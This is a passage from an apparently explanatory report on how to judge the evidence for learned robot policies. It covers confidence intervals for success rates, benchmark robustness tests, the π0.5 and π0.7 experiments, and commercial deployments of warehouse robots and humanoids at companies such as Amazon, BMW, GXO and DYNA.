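With $m = 14$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the factor is 2.3, so the 420 trials are equivalent to about 183 independent ones and the interval widens to 49%–64%. With $\rho = 0.3$, they are equivalent to about 86, and the interval is 46%–67%. Anyone with the success counts for each home could estimate $\rho$. According to ifanr, Figure's executives stressed that the robot had succeeded at least once in every home, but that is little evidence of how much success rates differed between homes. A robot with a true success rate of only 20% in some home would still have a 96% chance of at least one success in 14 independent trials there.

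These intervals also apply only to homes like the ones Figure rented. GeekPark's reporter thought the 30 homes still looked like well-lit show flats. Ifanr's reviewer doubted that rented homes contain all the mess of daily life, such as Lego bricks on the carpet or a charging cable stuck in the sofa, and more trials in the same homes would not resolve that doubt.

### What the pretraining comparison adds

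The difference between the two columns of the table is better established than the 56% itself. Both sets of policies had the same network design, the same data for each chore and the same tests, but only one set was pretrained on Index. The gap of 48 percentage points is far too large to be due to chance, even if results within each home are strongly correlated. Ifanr describes the evaluation as blind, which normally means that the people running the trials did not know which policy they were testing.

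The policies without Index were a weak baseline, though, because they started from random weights and learned only from the data for their chore. Most VLAs, including Helix 02, start from a pretrained vision-language model. Figure's comparison shows that Index is much better than no pretraining, but not how much better it is than the usual starting point.

Figure also reported a *scaling law*, a formula that predicts how a model improves with more data. It trained four models of the same size on nested portions of Index, each portion twice as large as the last. With every doubling, the models got better at predicting the robot's next action. Figure used the first three results to predict the fourth model's error, and the prediction was off by 0.54% of the total change in error between the smallest portion and the largest.

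Scaling laws usually have the form

$$L(D) = E + B\,D^{-\beta},$$

where $L$ is the prediction error, or loss, $D$ is the amount of data, and $E$, $B$ and $\beta$ are constants. Three results are just enough to determine three constants. If Figure used this form, the fourth result was the only real test of the law, and the law passed it.

But the law predicts loss, while a robot's owner cares about success at tasks such as folding towels. Figure measured success only with and without Index, so we can't tell from its data whether doubling the amount of video would raise the success rate from 56% to 60% or to 80%. The company is still betting heavily on the law and has committed to an initial $3.5 billion of computing power.

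Nikolai Ensslen, a co-founder of the motion-control company Synapticon, praised Figure for publishing its success rates but drew the opposite conclusion from them. He argued that they prove imitation learning cannot generalise, because a system that generalises works in a new place every time. According to GeekPark, some engineers now judge generalisation this strictly partly because GPT-6 can attempt physical tasks it has no specific training for, get feedback and correct itself.

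Ensslen's conclusion holds only if the unfamiliar homes caused the failures, and Figure's data give some reason to doubt that they did. According to Tencent Technology, Figure compared Helix 2.5 with a Helix 02 policy trained for the same task on data from the test location. The two had similar success rates, although Helix 2.5 used half as much data for the task. The similar rates suggest that unfamiliar surroundings may not be the main problem. However, Helix 02 is an older model, and Helix 2.5 might do much better with on-site training. Testing the same model with and without that training would show whether it does.

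### The same model with and without the test homes

Physical Intelligence had run that experiment 17 months earlier with π0.5, which controls a wheeled robot with two arms. The team trained versions of the model on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, using the same number of distinct examples for each version. They tested these versions in mock kitchens and bedrooms that were not in their training data. The tasks were putting dishes in a sink, packing items into a drawer, putting away laundry and making a bed. Performance generally rose with the number of locations. The version trained on 104 locations performed about as well as a control model trained on data from the test rooms.

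In this experiment, the robot performed almost as well in unfamiliar rooms as in familiar ones once its training had covered about a hundred rooms. It performed much worse when the team left out the rest of the training data, even with a policy that had trained in the test rooms.

Another experiment in Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) shows which training data helped. The robot had to move named objects into a drawer, and the objects belonged to categories missing from its training data. The full model succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 74% when trained without web images and text, and 31% when trained without data from stationary robots in many other homes. The model with the 31% success rate was still trained on about 400 hours of recordings from the wheeled robots it controlled.

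Physical Intelligence's 94% is a success rate for single objects, whereas the 40% that Figure's Helix 2.5 scored for tidying toys is a success rate for whole rooms. A robot that gets each object right 94% of the time would put away 14 in a row in about 42% of attempts ($0.94^{14} \approx 0.42$). Most of the apparent gap could therefore come from the scoring, but the tasks and the robots were also different, so this doesn't show that the two models are equally good.

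Physical Intelligence also tested π0.5 in three real homes, with ten trials of each task. The results were similar to those from the mock rooms, which supports using mock rooms for experiments that need many repetitions. The score measured task progress, so a robot that put half the dishes in the sink got about 50%.

### A new body

The next kind of novelty is a robot body that has never done the task. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a skill learned on one robot works on another. Most of the folding data came from a pair of light arms, but in the test the model folded shirts and towels with two UR5e arms, which are larger, heavier industrial machines. The model had trained on other tasks with UR5e arms, but never on folding laundry with them.

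On the light arms, human operators often tilt the gripper and press the fabric against the table before they lift it. Copying these movements on the UR5e would not have worked well. π0.7 instead grasped the cloth from straight above, which suits the way the UR5e arms are mounted. It did even better when a second network gave it generated images of what the scene should look like a moment later.

For comparison, ten experienced operators folded shirts by teleoperating the same arms. They averaged 375 hours of practice on various robots but had never folded a shirt with this one. The operators succeeded 80.6% of the time and π0.7 succeeded 80% of the time. On task progress, the operators scored 90.9% and the model scored 85.6%.

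The result is impressive, although it compares the model with people on their first attempts, who would presumably improve with practice. The strength of the evidence for a match also depends on the number of folds. The 95% interval around the 80% success rate would be 49% to 94% with ten folds and 71% to 87% with 100.

### New instructions and new tasks

Ai and colleagues also tested for a fault that Zhang and colleagues later examined in π0.5, in which the robot repeats what it did in training even when the instruction is different. In the π0.7 training data, clearing a table always meant putting the rubbish in the bin and the dishes in a tub. The team asked the robot to put the rubbish in the tub and the dishes in the bin. They also asked it to move food from the microwave to the fridge, when it had trained only on moving food from the fridge to the microwave. The earlier models π0.5 and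 π0.6 struggled with both requests, and π0.7 did much better, though for the microwave task it needed the generated images as well as the language instruction.

The robot could do some short tasks without any robot data for them, such as pressing the plunger of a French press or wiping a pair of headphones, but it could not do longer ones this way. When the team told it only to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, it failed because the job has several stages and can take five minutes. It could do the job if a person talked it through each step, with instructions such as "open the air fryer". The team then trained a second policy on these spoken instructions to replace the person. With this policy, the robot worked on its own about as well as it had with live instructions, and nobody had to steer its arms to teach it the task.

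Physical Intelligence's own robot data contained no examples of cooking with an air fryer, but videos of people and outside datasets showed similar appliances in other situations. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that training data this varied makes it hard to quantify how novel their test instructions are. The problem will get worse as datasets grow, because searching millions of videos for everything that resembles a test is harder than listing 30 homes that a robot has never entered.

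One partial answer is to let somebody else choose the tasks. The roboticist Benjie Holson proposed a "Robot Olympics" of everyday jobs, with bronze, silver and gold tasks in five categories. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes the company's attempt to win the medals with a model based on π0.6, fine-tuned on each task, usually with less than nine hours of new data. The company reports winning gold in three categories, for going through a self-closing door, using a key and washing a greasy pan. In the other two it reports silver, for turning a sock inside out and picking up mock dog mess with a bag. It judged the two remaining gold tasks physically impossible for its robot, because the gripper is too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and the robot could peel an orange only with a tool, which the rules forbid.

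The robot earned a medal for managing a task, even if it could not do so reliably. Its success rate averaged 52%, and its task progress averaged 72%. As in Figure's test, pretraining made a large difference. A standard vision-language model, fine-tuned on the same tasks but without Physical Intelligence's robot pretraining, never succeeded and averaged 9% progress. This comparison is stronger than Figure's in one respect, because the baseline did not start from random weights.

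### What a video can hide

Physical Intelligence published its 52% next to its videos. Without the number, viewers would have had no way to guess it, because a policy that fails half the time can still produce a perfect recording. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If a policy succeeds in 52% of attempts, filming two attempts gives a 77% chance of recording at least one success, and filming five gives a 97% chance. Even with a 10% success rate, filming 20 attempts gives an 88% chance. A long uncut video of repeated work is better evidence than a short clip, unless the company chose it from many such videos.

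Figure released about four hours of video from the 30 homes. *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026), from the Chinese outlet Zhidx (智东西), describes a clip in which the robot tidies a living room in about a minute and a half. If the average success took only that long, the 237 successes would fill almost six hours, so four hours of video at normal speed is probably a selection. The video is useful for seeing how the robot moves and how it recovers when it misses a toy, while the count of 237 in 420 measures how often it finishes.

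Speeding up a video can easily hide how slowly a robot works. Zhidx reports that Helix 2.5 took more than five minutes to fold four towels. At four times normal speed, a video of this would last little more than a minute. Viewers can sometimes notice the speed-up from how people or falling objects move in the background, but there are few clues in an empty room.

Teleoperation is harder still to detect. When 1X began taking household orders for Neo, it relied on remote operators in virtual-reality headsets for almost anything complicated, including, according to Ifanr, fetching water from the fridge, loading a dishwasher and folding a sweater. A video of such work can fairly demonstrate the hardware, but it isn't evidence about a learned policy unless the company states whether a person was controlling the robot.

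Test results also depend on the scene and objects the tester chooses. A policy that barely uses its cameras can score well if the tester puts every object where it stood in training. After Figure's Helix 02 demonstration, Zhao asked why the robot had handled only plastic tableware, and Adcock replied with a video of it handling glass. The video was fair evidence that the robot could handle glass at all, but one video could not show how often it would break glasses.

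### Nine successes in ten

Even an honest tester who films everything can mislead readers by running too few trials. If a robot succeeds in nine of ten attempts, the formula used above for Figure's results gives $0.90 \pm 0.19$, an interval that extends to an impossible 109%. The formula fails here because it estimates the spread from the observed success rate, which is imprecise after only ten trials.

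A better method, the Wilson interval, considers every possible true rate $p$ and keeps those that are close enough to the observed rate $\hat p$:

$$|\hat p - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At $p = 0.60$, the left side is 0.30 and the right side is 0.304, so 60% just qualifies. At $p = 0.55$, the left side is 0.35 and the right side is 0.31, so 55% does not qualify. At the other end, 98% qualifies and 99% does not. Nine successes in ten trials are therefore compatible with a true success rate of roughly 60% to 98%. A robot with a true rate of 60% would succeed nine or ten times in about one ten-trial test in 22, so a laboratory that tests many policies will see this happen.

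More trials narrow the interval, but slowly. Here is what an observed rate of 90% is worth:

| Trials | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 60% to 98% |
| 50 | 45 | 79% to 96% |
| 200 | 180 | 85% to 93% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 88% to 92% |

Comparing two policies takes even more trials. If two policies both have a true success rate of 75% and each is run ten times, their results will differ by three or more successes about 19% of the time, so nine successes against six is weak evidence that one policy is better. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 80% and 90%, a laboratory needs about 200 trials of each policy. At five minutes a trial, plus the time to crumple the towels again, those 400 trials take more than a working week of robot time.

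Physical Intelligence ran into this limit when it tested π0.5. In cleaning tests with ten trials per policy and task, it found no statistically significant difference between the full model and one trained without web data. Web data did help in the drawer test, which included unfamiliar kinds of objects, and in a test of how well the model chose the next step of a chore.

### Benchmarks with the scene changed

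Simulation makes it easy to run many trials, but if the test scene is unrepresentative, they give a precise estimate that doesn't reflect performance elsewhere. The LIBERO benchmark is the best-known example of this problem. *LIBERO-PRO* found that models' performance nearly collapsed when the testers moved objects, and that models carried on with the same grasping motion when the target was replaced with an unrelated object or the instruction with gibberish.

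A companion benchmark, *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), changed seven aspects of the tasks, including the camera angle, the lighting, the background and the robot's starting posture. Modest changes to some of these cut success rates from 95% to below 30%. Models were especially sensitive to the camera angle and the starting posture. Rewording the instruction had little effect, and further tests suggested that this was because the models largely ignored the instruction rather than because they understood the different wordings. Newer policies cope far better with many such changes, but a score on standard LIBERO still doesn't show whether a particular policy does.

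The length of the task matters as much as the scene, because a longer task gives the robot more chances to fail. BEHAVIOR-1K simulates household activities in which a robot has to move between rooms, open things and use both arms. The winning entry in its 2025 challenge, which covered 50 of these activities, was an adapted version of π0.5. It scored 26%, including partial credit for unfinished work. Policies score much higher on RLBench, an older benchmark of mostly short tasks for a single arm. Both benchmarks are simulations, so the difference between these scores can't be due to the gap between simulation and reality, which people sometimes blame for low household scores.

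### Tests that can tell policies apart

The Toyota Research Institute ran a more rigorous comparison for *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), testing whether a policy pretrained on many tasks beats one trained from scratch on a single task. The team ran about 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation. They tested the policies in random order, and the people conducting the real trials did not know which policy they were running.

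Running trials in random order keeps a gradual change, such as a loosening gripper or fading daylight, from hurting one policy more than another. Blinding keeps an operator from setting up slightly easier scenes for a favourite policy or scoring it more leniently. The simulated trials provide a large sample, and the real ones show whether the simulated ranking holds on hardware. Even 1,800 real trials give small samples once divided among several policies and many tasks, so the researchers reported the statistical uncertainty as well as the averages.

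After fine-tuning, Toyota's pretrained policies succeeded more often than the single-task ones and coped better with changed conditions. They also learned new tasks from a fraction of the data. These results agree with the comparisons by Figure and Physical Intelligence, but Toyota's policies were smaller diffusion models, and the single-task policies it compared them with were a respectable alternative that many laboratories use.

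PhAIL, another benchmark on real hardware, tests policies on commercial picking, which means moving items from one container to another as a warehouse worker would. It measures how many items the robot moves per hour. A robot that drops every item three times before succeeding can still empty the container, but it will move fewer items per hour.

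## Which learned robots are in paid use

Factories worldwide had five million industrial robots in operation in 2025, more than twice as many as seven years earlier. They installed more than 600,000 new robots that year, 59% of them in China, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026).

Learned policies control only a small fraction of these machines. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) counts any "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator" with at least three axes, so its total includes arms that replay stored positions and arms that run a neural network. Epoch AI found that the large majority of deployed industrial robots follow a script or a human operator. One of its examples is an arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times, a job that a learned policy could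 do little to improve.

The federation counts service robots separately. Companies shipped almost 250,000 of them for professional use in 2025, including 117,000 for transport and logistics. Many of these machines navigate buildings on their own, but they don't necessarily use one large network to compute their movements. Epoch AI notes that the jobs autonomous robots already do commercially, such as warehouse picking and delivery, are fairly simple, and that purpose-built systems work well for them. The robot foundation models used to fold laundry in laboratories have a much shorter commercial record.

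### What robot counts leave out

Published figures often don't distinguish between robots that have been built, shipped, installed or put to useful work. A newly built robot may sit in stock, and a shipped one may wait months for installation. An installed robot may stand idle or dance at trade fairs, and one that does useful work may still need a person to intervene every few minutes.

The market research firm Counterpoint Research estimated that customers installed about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 (Robotics & Automation News, 2026). In August 2026, the firm forecast more than 50,000 shipments for 2026, an increase of 210%. That implies about 16,000 shipments in 2025 (50,000 ÷ 3.1), so the firm seems to use "installed" and "shipped" for the same count. If so, the count doesn't show how many of the shipped robots had been installed.

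For ordinary industrial robots, the difference between the number installed and the number in operation is easier to see. The number operating worldwide grew by 9%, or about 410,000, in a year with more than 600,000 installations, so close to 200,000 older robots must have gone out of service.

Loki Robotics claims that its wheeled cleaning robots have worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for over six months. But Epoch AI reports that the company acknowledges the robots needed teleoperation in many unusual situations.

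### Picking and unloading in warehouses

Robots that handle objects have been most successful commercially in warehouses. Amazon's Vulcan arm picks items from storage pods and stows them in compartments. It handles books and bottles as well as bags of sweets, which it has to grip more gently. According to Epoch AI, it is nearly as fast as a person on each operation and gets more done over a long day because it takes no breaks.

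Amazon could arrange the work to suit the arm. Vulcan always stands in front of the same kind of storage, so little changes between picks except the item. Each task is to move an item from one container to another, which takes a plan of only two or three steps. When Vulcan can't handle an item, it calls for a person, which happens rarely. A household robot has none of these advantages, because the furniture differs from home to home and the owner may be at work when the robot gets stuck.

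Keeping people away from Vulcan's arm also helps, because the arm can move fast without the risk of hitting someone. Epoch AI writes that Vulcan operates in a "humanless zone" and later that robots like it work "among humans". Both statements can be true if the building has staff but the arm's own area does not. This separation prevents the arm from working wherever the warehouse is short of staff, and Vulcan's hardware limits it to small horizontal and vertical movements.

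Boston Dynamics' Stretch moves heavy cardboard boxes from containers onto a conveyor belt, for example in warehouses of the clothing company Gap. It appears to be faster than people. The boxes vary in weight, but they have flat sides and stand inside a container, which limits where they can be. An employee has to bring Stretch to the right place, and it is autonomous only while unloading. Epoch AI estimates its price at $300,000 to $500,000. Spread over five years, a price of $400,000 is $80,000 a year before maintenance. That expense is much easier to justify if the robot works two or three shifts a day.

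Roboticists told Epoch AI in interviews that such warehouse robots are more than 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%. A robot that is 99% reliable fails ten times as often as one that is 99.9% reliable, and interviews are weaker evidence than a log of every pick. The commercial evidence is stronger for Stretch than for Vulcan, because outside companies pay for Stretch. Amazon built Vulcan for its own warehouses and still officially called it a beta version a year before the assessment.

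A robot that Amazon announces publicly may not stay in use. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon's latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025), published on the company's news site in October 2025, presented Blue Jay as a system that coordinates several robot arms. According to an update to the article dated 25 February 2026, Amazon no longer uses Blue Jay in its operations, though it plans to keep using the underlying technology.

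Most of Amazon's fleet of more than a million robotic units has limited autonomy and moves goods without handling individual items. Reuters' *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026) describes an upgraded mobile robot, unveiled in June, that responds to conversational prompts. This may make the robot easier to direct, but understanding requests does not enable it to grip individual items.

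### Ten months at BMW

Humanoids have a shorter record than warehouse arms. Figure 02, one of the better-documented cases, worked at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. After a first trial there in 2024, BMW Group said the plant had no Figure robots and no definite timetable for getting any.

The robot returned for ten months in 2025. Its only job was to pick up sheet metal parts and position them for welding. BMW Group reports that it worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday and moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 operating hours, taking roughly 1.2 million steps. BMW also says it supported the production of more than 30,000 X3 cars, which works out at about three parts per car.

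These totals give an average of 72 parts per operating hour, or one every 50 seconds, with about 13 steps per part. The robot also seems to have often not been running, since its 1,250 operating hours are 58% of the approximately 2,150 hours in ten months of ten-hour weekdays. Holidays and repairs would account for some of the difference, and BMW may have started with shorter shifts. The totals don't include the number of interventions, so they can't be used to calculate an autonomy rate.

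BMW concluded that humanoids can safely do precise, repetitive work under real production conditions, but its pilot supports this only for one job at one station. A robot that does a single job competes with machines built for that job, and Epoch AI expects those machines to outperform a learned robot that can't transfer its skill to other work. The argument for a humanoid is much stronger if the factory can move it between jobs.

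BMW and Figure are now trying a newer robot, Figure 03, on a second job. BMW Group (2026) announced in June that the robot would start on *sequencing* in Spartanburg. Parts arrive unsorted in large containers, and the robot has to place them on a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them. An automated vehicle then takes the trolley to the workers. The unsorted parts will probably make this harder than the sheet metal job, since in Töper and colleagues' bin-picking trials the arm ran out of usable grasps with half of the parts still in the bin. BMW says development is continuing both at the plant and at Figure, so the new job is also a pilot.

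BMW is testing Hexagon's humanoid robot AEON in Germany. Hexagon's *BMW deploys the humanoid robot AEON in production sites in Germany* describes a first test deployment in Leipzig in December 2025, after laboratory trials, and another planned from April 2026.

### Digit and Apollo in GXO's warehouses

The logistics company GXO, which runs warehouses for other businesses, went further towards paying for humanoids in June 2024, when it signed a multi-year agreement with Agility Robotics for Digit, a two-legged robot that carries totes (plastic storage boxes) in a warehouse in Georgia. Agility announced in November 2025 that Digit had moved more than 100,000 totes, which is roughly 200 a day over about 17 months. A person taking 30 seconds per tote would move 200 in under two hours. The contract therefore shows that a customer will pay for a humanoid, but it is weak evidence that the robot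 is worth its cost.

GXO's agreement with Apptronik involves more robots, but most of the work is still to come. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the companies, partners since 2024, will expand their trials of the Apollo robot in working warehouses from 2027. The trials will test Apollo at picking, packing, sorting and moving cases, and each use must meet agreed targets for productivity, safety and operations. If the trials succeed, deployment will begin in North America in late 2027 and could reach 1,000 robots over four years.

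The thousand is therefore a maximum, and GXO could end up with far fewer. The companies plan to offer Apollo as "Robotics-as-a-Service", in which the customer pays to use a robot instead of buying it. Under such contracts, the supplier usually bears more of the cost of breakdowns, which makes a new kind of machine less risky to try.

### Humanoids on Chinese production lines

Chinese companies made more than 97% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026). AgiBot, the largest manufacturer, has placed groups of its G2 robots on production lines at the consumer electronics maker Longcheer Technology and the car parts maker Joyson Electronics. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) describes these deployments as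 real industrial progress but does not give the number of robots on each line, their speed compared with workers, or the terms of the contracts.

UBTECH sells its humanoids mainly to car and electronics makers. It has raised its 2026 shipment target for the Walker S series from 2,000–3,000 robots to 5,000. It delivered about a thousand humanoids of all kinds in the first half of the year, so it would have to deliver about four times as many in the second half to meet that target. UBTECH also has a service agreement abroad, with Airbus. Counterpoint Research's *Chinese Enterprises Leading Global Commercialization Wave of Humanoid Robots* cites it as one sign of the industry's expansion, but a service agreement can cover anything from a feasibility study to daily work.

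The battery maker CATL claims that the humanoids inserting connectors into its battery packs work at human speed, in addition to the 99% reliability already mentioned. The connectors sit on flexible cables that twist and sag, which makes the task harder than plugging in a USB stick. If CATL's figures are right, this is one of the few humanoid deployments with the speed and reliability that a factory would normally require. Galbot, another Chinese company, announced in March 2026 that its own robot had passed tests on CATL's lines. According to Counterpoint Research, Galbot has developed VLAs specifically for industrial work.

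Researchers disagree about how much factories would gain from robots like these. Epoch AI describes one view, that manufacturers have already split their work into narrow tasks for machines and thinking tasks for people, so few jobs remain for a more dexterous robot. The opposing argument is that smaller companies often can't justify a custom assembly line, so a general-purpose robot might be the first automation they can afford. The large battery, car and electronics companies now testing humanoids can afford custom lines, so their pilots provide little evidence about whether smaller companies would benefit.

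### Where the humanoids went in 2026

Most new humanoids don't go to factories at all. Counterpoint Research estimates that manufacturers shipped more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. AgiBot shipped about 9,700 and Unitree more than 7,000. The firm gives percentages for each use, which correspond to roughly these numbers:

| Use | Share | Robots |
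|---|---|---|
| Entertainment, performances, data production and research | about 63% | 13,900 |
| Service and guidance, including shops | 19% | 4,200 |
| Manufacturing | 13% | 2,900 |
| Warehousing and logistics | 5% | 1,100 |

The first share is what remains after the other three, and it agrees with the firm's own description of "above 60%".

So about 4,000 humanoids went to factories and warehouses in six months. The International Federation of Robotics expects factories to install 655,000 industrial robots in 2026. If they install half of those in six months, industry is adding about one humanoid for every 80 conventional robots.

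Many of the other sales serve a real commercial purpose. AgiBot's X2 is popular in China's market for rented entertainment robots, and someone who hires one for a show gets what they paid for, even if it only replays a rehearsed routine. In data production, people often steer the robots to record training data for future policies, so the owner profits from the recordings even if the robot can do nothing by itself. Counterpoint Research calls unmanned pharmacies and other retail sites important places for collecting data, so some robots in shops also serve this purpose.

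TechNode, citing the Chinese site IT Home, reports about 19,100 shipments in the same six months, more than 70% of them for "industrial and commercial applications". The difference in the totals is modest for a young market. The 70% is compatible with Counterpoint's shares only if "commercial" includes many of the robots rented out for shows or used to greet customers, which seems likely. IDC (2026), another market research firm, found that performances, education, data collection and guided tours made up more than 85% of deployments. That is close to the 82% in the first two rows of the table, and makes it even less plausible that the 70% refers to factory work.

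Counterpoint Research, a firm that covers the industry, expects service and industrial work to overtake entertainment and research as the main source of demand within five years. This forecast depends on the current pilots turning into lasting contracts.

### Towels, napkins and gravel

DYNA Robotics has some of the clearest evidence of a learned policy in paid use. Its robots fold towels for Monster Laundry, among other businesses. Epoch AI reports that they folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and that 99% passed the quality check, which left about 2,000 for someone to refold. The 99% figure does not measure how often people helped the robots.

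In a separate test, DYNA's model folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without an intervention, with a success rate of 99.4%. Epoch AI puts its speed at about 60% of a person's. However, the robot averaged about one napkin every 102 seconds, so a person would have to take about a minute per napkin, which is slow unless the fold is elaborate. In the laundry, a single robot would have had to fold a towel every 39 seconds, day and night, to finish 200,000 in three months. DYNA must have used several robots there or folded towels much faster than napkins.

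A robot that works 20 hours a day has to reach 40% of human speed to match one eight-hour human shift. Epoch AI argues that speed is not the main obstacle, because robots are typically three to ten times slower than people but can work 20 hours a day. In that time, a robot at 60% of human speed does 12 hours' worth of human work, but one that is three times slower than a person does less than seven. Speed matters less in a home, where the owner may not care whether the laundry takes 20 minutes or two hours.

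DYNA's success also depends on the items being uniform. Towels and napkins from commercial clients come in a few sizes, while a household's laundry basket may contain anything from socks to a fitted sheet. DYNA has shown a robot folding about 40 shirts per hour in different fabrics and sizes, but no robot folds the full range of ordinary clothes commercially. Epoch AI therefore classifies laundry folding as a whole as only "validated in lab".

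Physical Intelligence sells access to its models rather than selling robots. In October 2026 it opened a test version of an online service that lets other companies adapt its models to their own machines. Customers upload recordings, fine-tune a model on Physical Intelligence's computers and run it over the internet. According to its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), Physical Intelligence had already worked closely with several companies, including CloudChef, AgRobotics, Weave, Ultra and an unnamed partner in dairy farming. A larger group, including Chef Robotics and Formic, tried the service early.

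The example closest to ordinary paid work is a wheel loader in Utah. The company Actor uses one of the models to scoop up material and tip it into a dump truck. Physical Intelligence calls this a real commercial deployment. No operator sits in the machine, but someone may supervise it remotely. The work suits a learned policy well. The pile changes shape with every scoop, so a fixed script would soon fail, and small errors do little harm, since a bucket that enters the pile 10 cm too far to the left still comes out full.

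Another early user, Almond, worked with the service for four days to get its two-armed robot to remove rough edges from spacers that go into the robot itself. The short setup time is an encouraging sign for the cost of new tasks, although Almond had no outside customer to satisfy.

Customers still have to collect data for each job. Physical Intelligence describes the same routine across its collaborations, which is to record demonstrations, train the model, test it on the robot, and use the failures to choose what to record next. The failures included a garment that was inside out and an ingredient that would not stay in its scoop. In the tests in unfamiliar homes, by contrast, the robot had no local data.

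Most of the companies ran their models over the internet, and some had connection problems. Each chunk of actions from π0 covers only one second of movement, so a robot that loses its connection for longer runs out of actions to execute. Reception tends to be worse on farms and in quarries than in laboratories.

### The deployments on the five-stage scale

Each row below covers one robot at one job. Epoch AI assigned the stages for Vulcan and Stretch, and the others are based on the evidence described above. "Production" means continuing work with some sign that the robot meets the customer's requirements. Digit counts as a pilot despite its multi-year contract, because 200 totes a day are too few to establish its economic value. A dash marks a missing figure.

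| Robot and job | Scale | Speed compared with people | Commercial status | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulcan, picking and stowing | — | Close to equal | Used by Amazon, its developer | Production |
| Stretch, unloading boxes | Gap warehouses, among others | Apparently faster | On sale | Production |
| DYNA, folding uniform towels | 200,000 towels in three months | About 60%, on napkins | Work for a commercial laundry | Production |
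| CATL's humanoids, inserting connectors | — | Equal, according to CATL | Used in CATL's own factory | Production, if CATL's figures are right |
| Actor's wheel loader, filling trucks | One machine shown | — | Commercial deployment | Pilot |
| Digit, carrying totes | 100,000 totes by November 2025 | — | Multi-year agreement with GXO | Pilot |
| Figure 02, loading sheet metal | 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours | — | Finished in 2025 | Pilot |
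| Figure 03, sequencing car parts | — | — | Announced in June 2026 | Pilot |
| AEON, work at BMW in Leipzig | Two test deployments, one of them planned | — | Test | Pilot |
| AgiBot G2, electronics and car parts | Groups of robots at two companies | — | Partnerships with manufacturers | Pilot |
| UBTECH humanoids, car and electronics factories | About 1,000 delivered in six months, all uses | — | Sold to manufacturers | Pilot |
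| Apollo, warehouse work | Up to 1,000 planned | — | Expanded trials from 2027 | Pilot |

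## Why a high success rate can be too low for a working shift

Figure's Helix 2.5 finished 56% of its chores in unfamiliar homes, which is clearly too low for a robot to work unattended. Even with a 99% success rate, a robot that packs 165 items an hour fails about 13 times in an eight-hour shift. Whether the robot is profitable depends largely on who deals with those failures and how long that takes.

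### Twenty steps at 99%

The arithmetic for Figure's towels and toys applies to any job whose $n$ steps must all succeed. If each step succeeds independently with probability $p$, the job succeeds with probability $S = p^n$. At 99% per step, a 20-step job succeeds only about 82% of the time. For the whole job to reach 99%, each step must succeed with probability $0.99^{1/20}$, or about 99.95%, which means about one error in 2,000 steps instead of one in 100.

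The formula treats every error as final, but a robot that drops a sock can usually pick it up again. If it recovers from a share $r$ of its failed steps, the success rate per step becomes

$$p' = p + (1-p)\,r.$$

With $p = 0.99$ and $r = 0.95$, this gives 0.9995. A robot that recovers from 19 of every 20 errors therefore completes 99% of its 20-step jobs, even though its first attempts succeed no more often than before. But recovery takes time, and it works only if the robot notices the error while it can still be undone. A robot that seals the wrong item in a parcel, for example, usually doesn't notice and continues with the next order.

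Failures are also often not independent. A garment that is inside out can cause trouble at every step of the fold, and so can a dirty camera. Suppose that one job in 20 is hard, with a success rate of 81.9% per step, and that the other 19 are easy, with 99.9% per step. The average is still 99%, but the results for whole jobs change:

| 20-step jobs, 99% average success per step | No retries | One retry per step |
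|---|---|---|
| Failures independent | 82% | 99.8% |
| Failures concentrated in the hard jobs | 93% | 97.6% |

Without retries, concentrated failures are better for the owner than independent ones, because most of them fall on a few jobs that would have failed anyway. But when the robot retries, 2.4% of jobs fail if failures are concentrated, compared with 0.2% if they are independent, because whatever caused the first failure is still there at the second attempt. Repeating the same movement on a hard item therefore helps much less than it would if failures were independent, so the robot has to try something different.

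### Weave's laundry and Ultra's parcels

*The Physical Intelligence Layer* (Physical Intelligence, February 2026) contains two accounts of the company's models in paid work, written by its partners Weave and Ultra. Both partners sell the robots they describe, so they have an interest in good results, but they also know best how the robots perform on the job.

Weave's robots fold laundry for businesses in the San Francisco Bay Area, including a laundromat. They handle long-sleeved shirts, shorts and trousers as well as T-shirts, a wider range than DYNA's uniform towels. Remote specialists step in when a fold would not be presentable. Weave reports that the robots worked autonomously for a larger share of the time with π0.6 than with π0.5.

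Weave also compared two fine-tuned versions of π0.6, only one of which included Weave's own data in its pretraining. The version with Weave's data had 50% fewer interventions per load of laundry and 42% fewer runs of two or more missed grasps, a measure that makes sense if misses tend to cluster. The scale of Weave's chart goes up to 20 interventions per load, so a specialist may still have stepped in several times per load after the improvement.

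Ultra's robots pack online orders at existing workstations in customers' warehouses. Ultra says earlier automation failed at this work because the items, the soft packaging and the surrounding machines vary so much. Its robots had a higher success rate with π0.6 than with π0.5, and adding Ultra's data to the pretraining raised throughput further, on a chart that spans 125 to 175 items an hour. Ultra also found that π0.6 uses a wider variety of strategies when something unusual happens, which should help with hard items for which simple retries fail.

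The best-known figure comes from Ultra's continuous video of a robot packing orders "for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy". Ultra does not state how long the shift was or what it counted as autonomy, so the remaining 3.6%, when a person helped, could be a share of the time or of the items.

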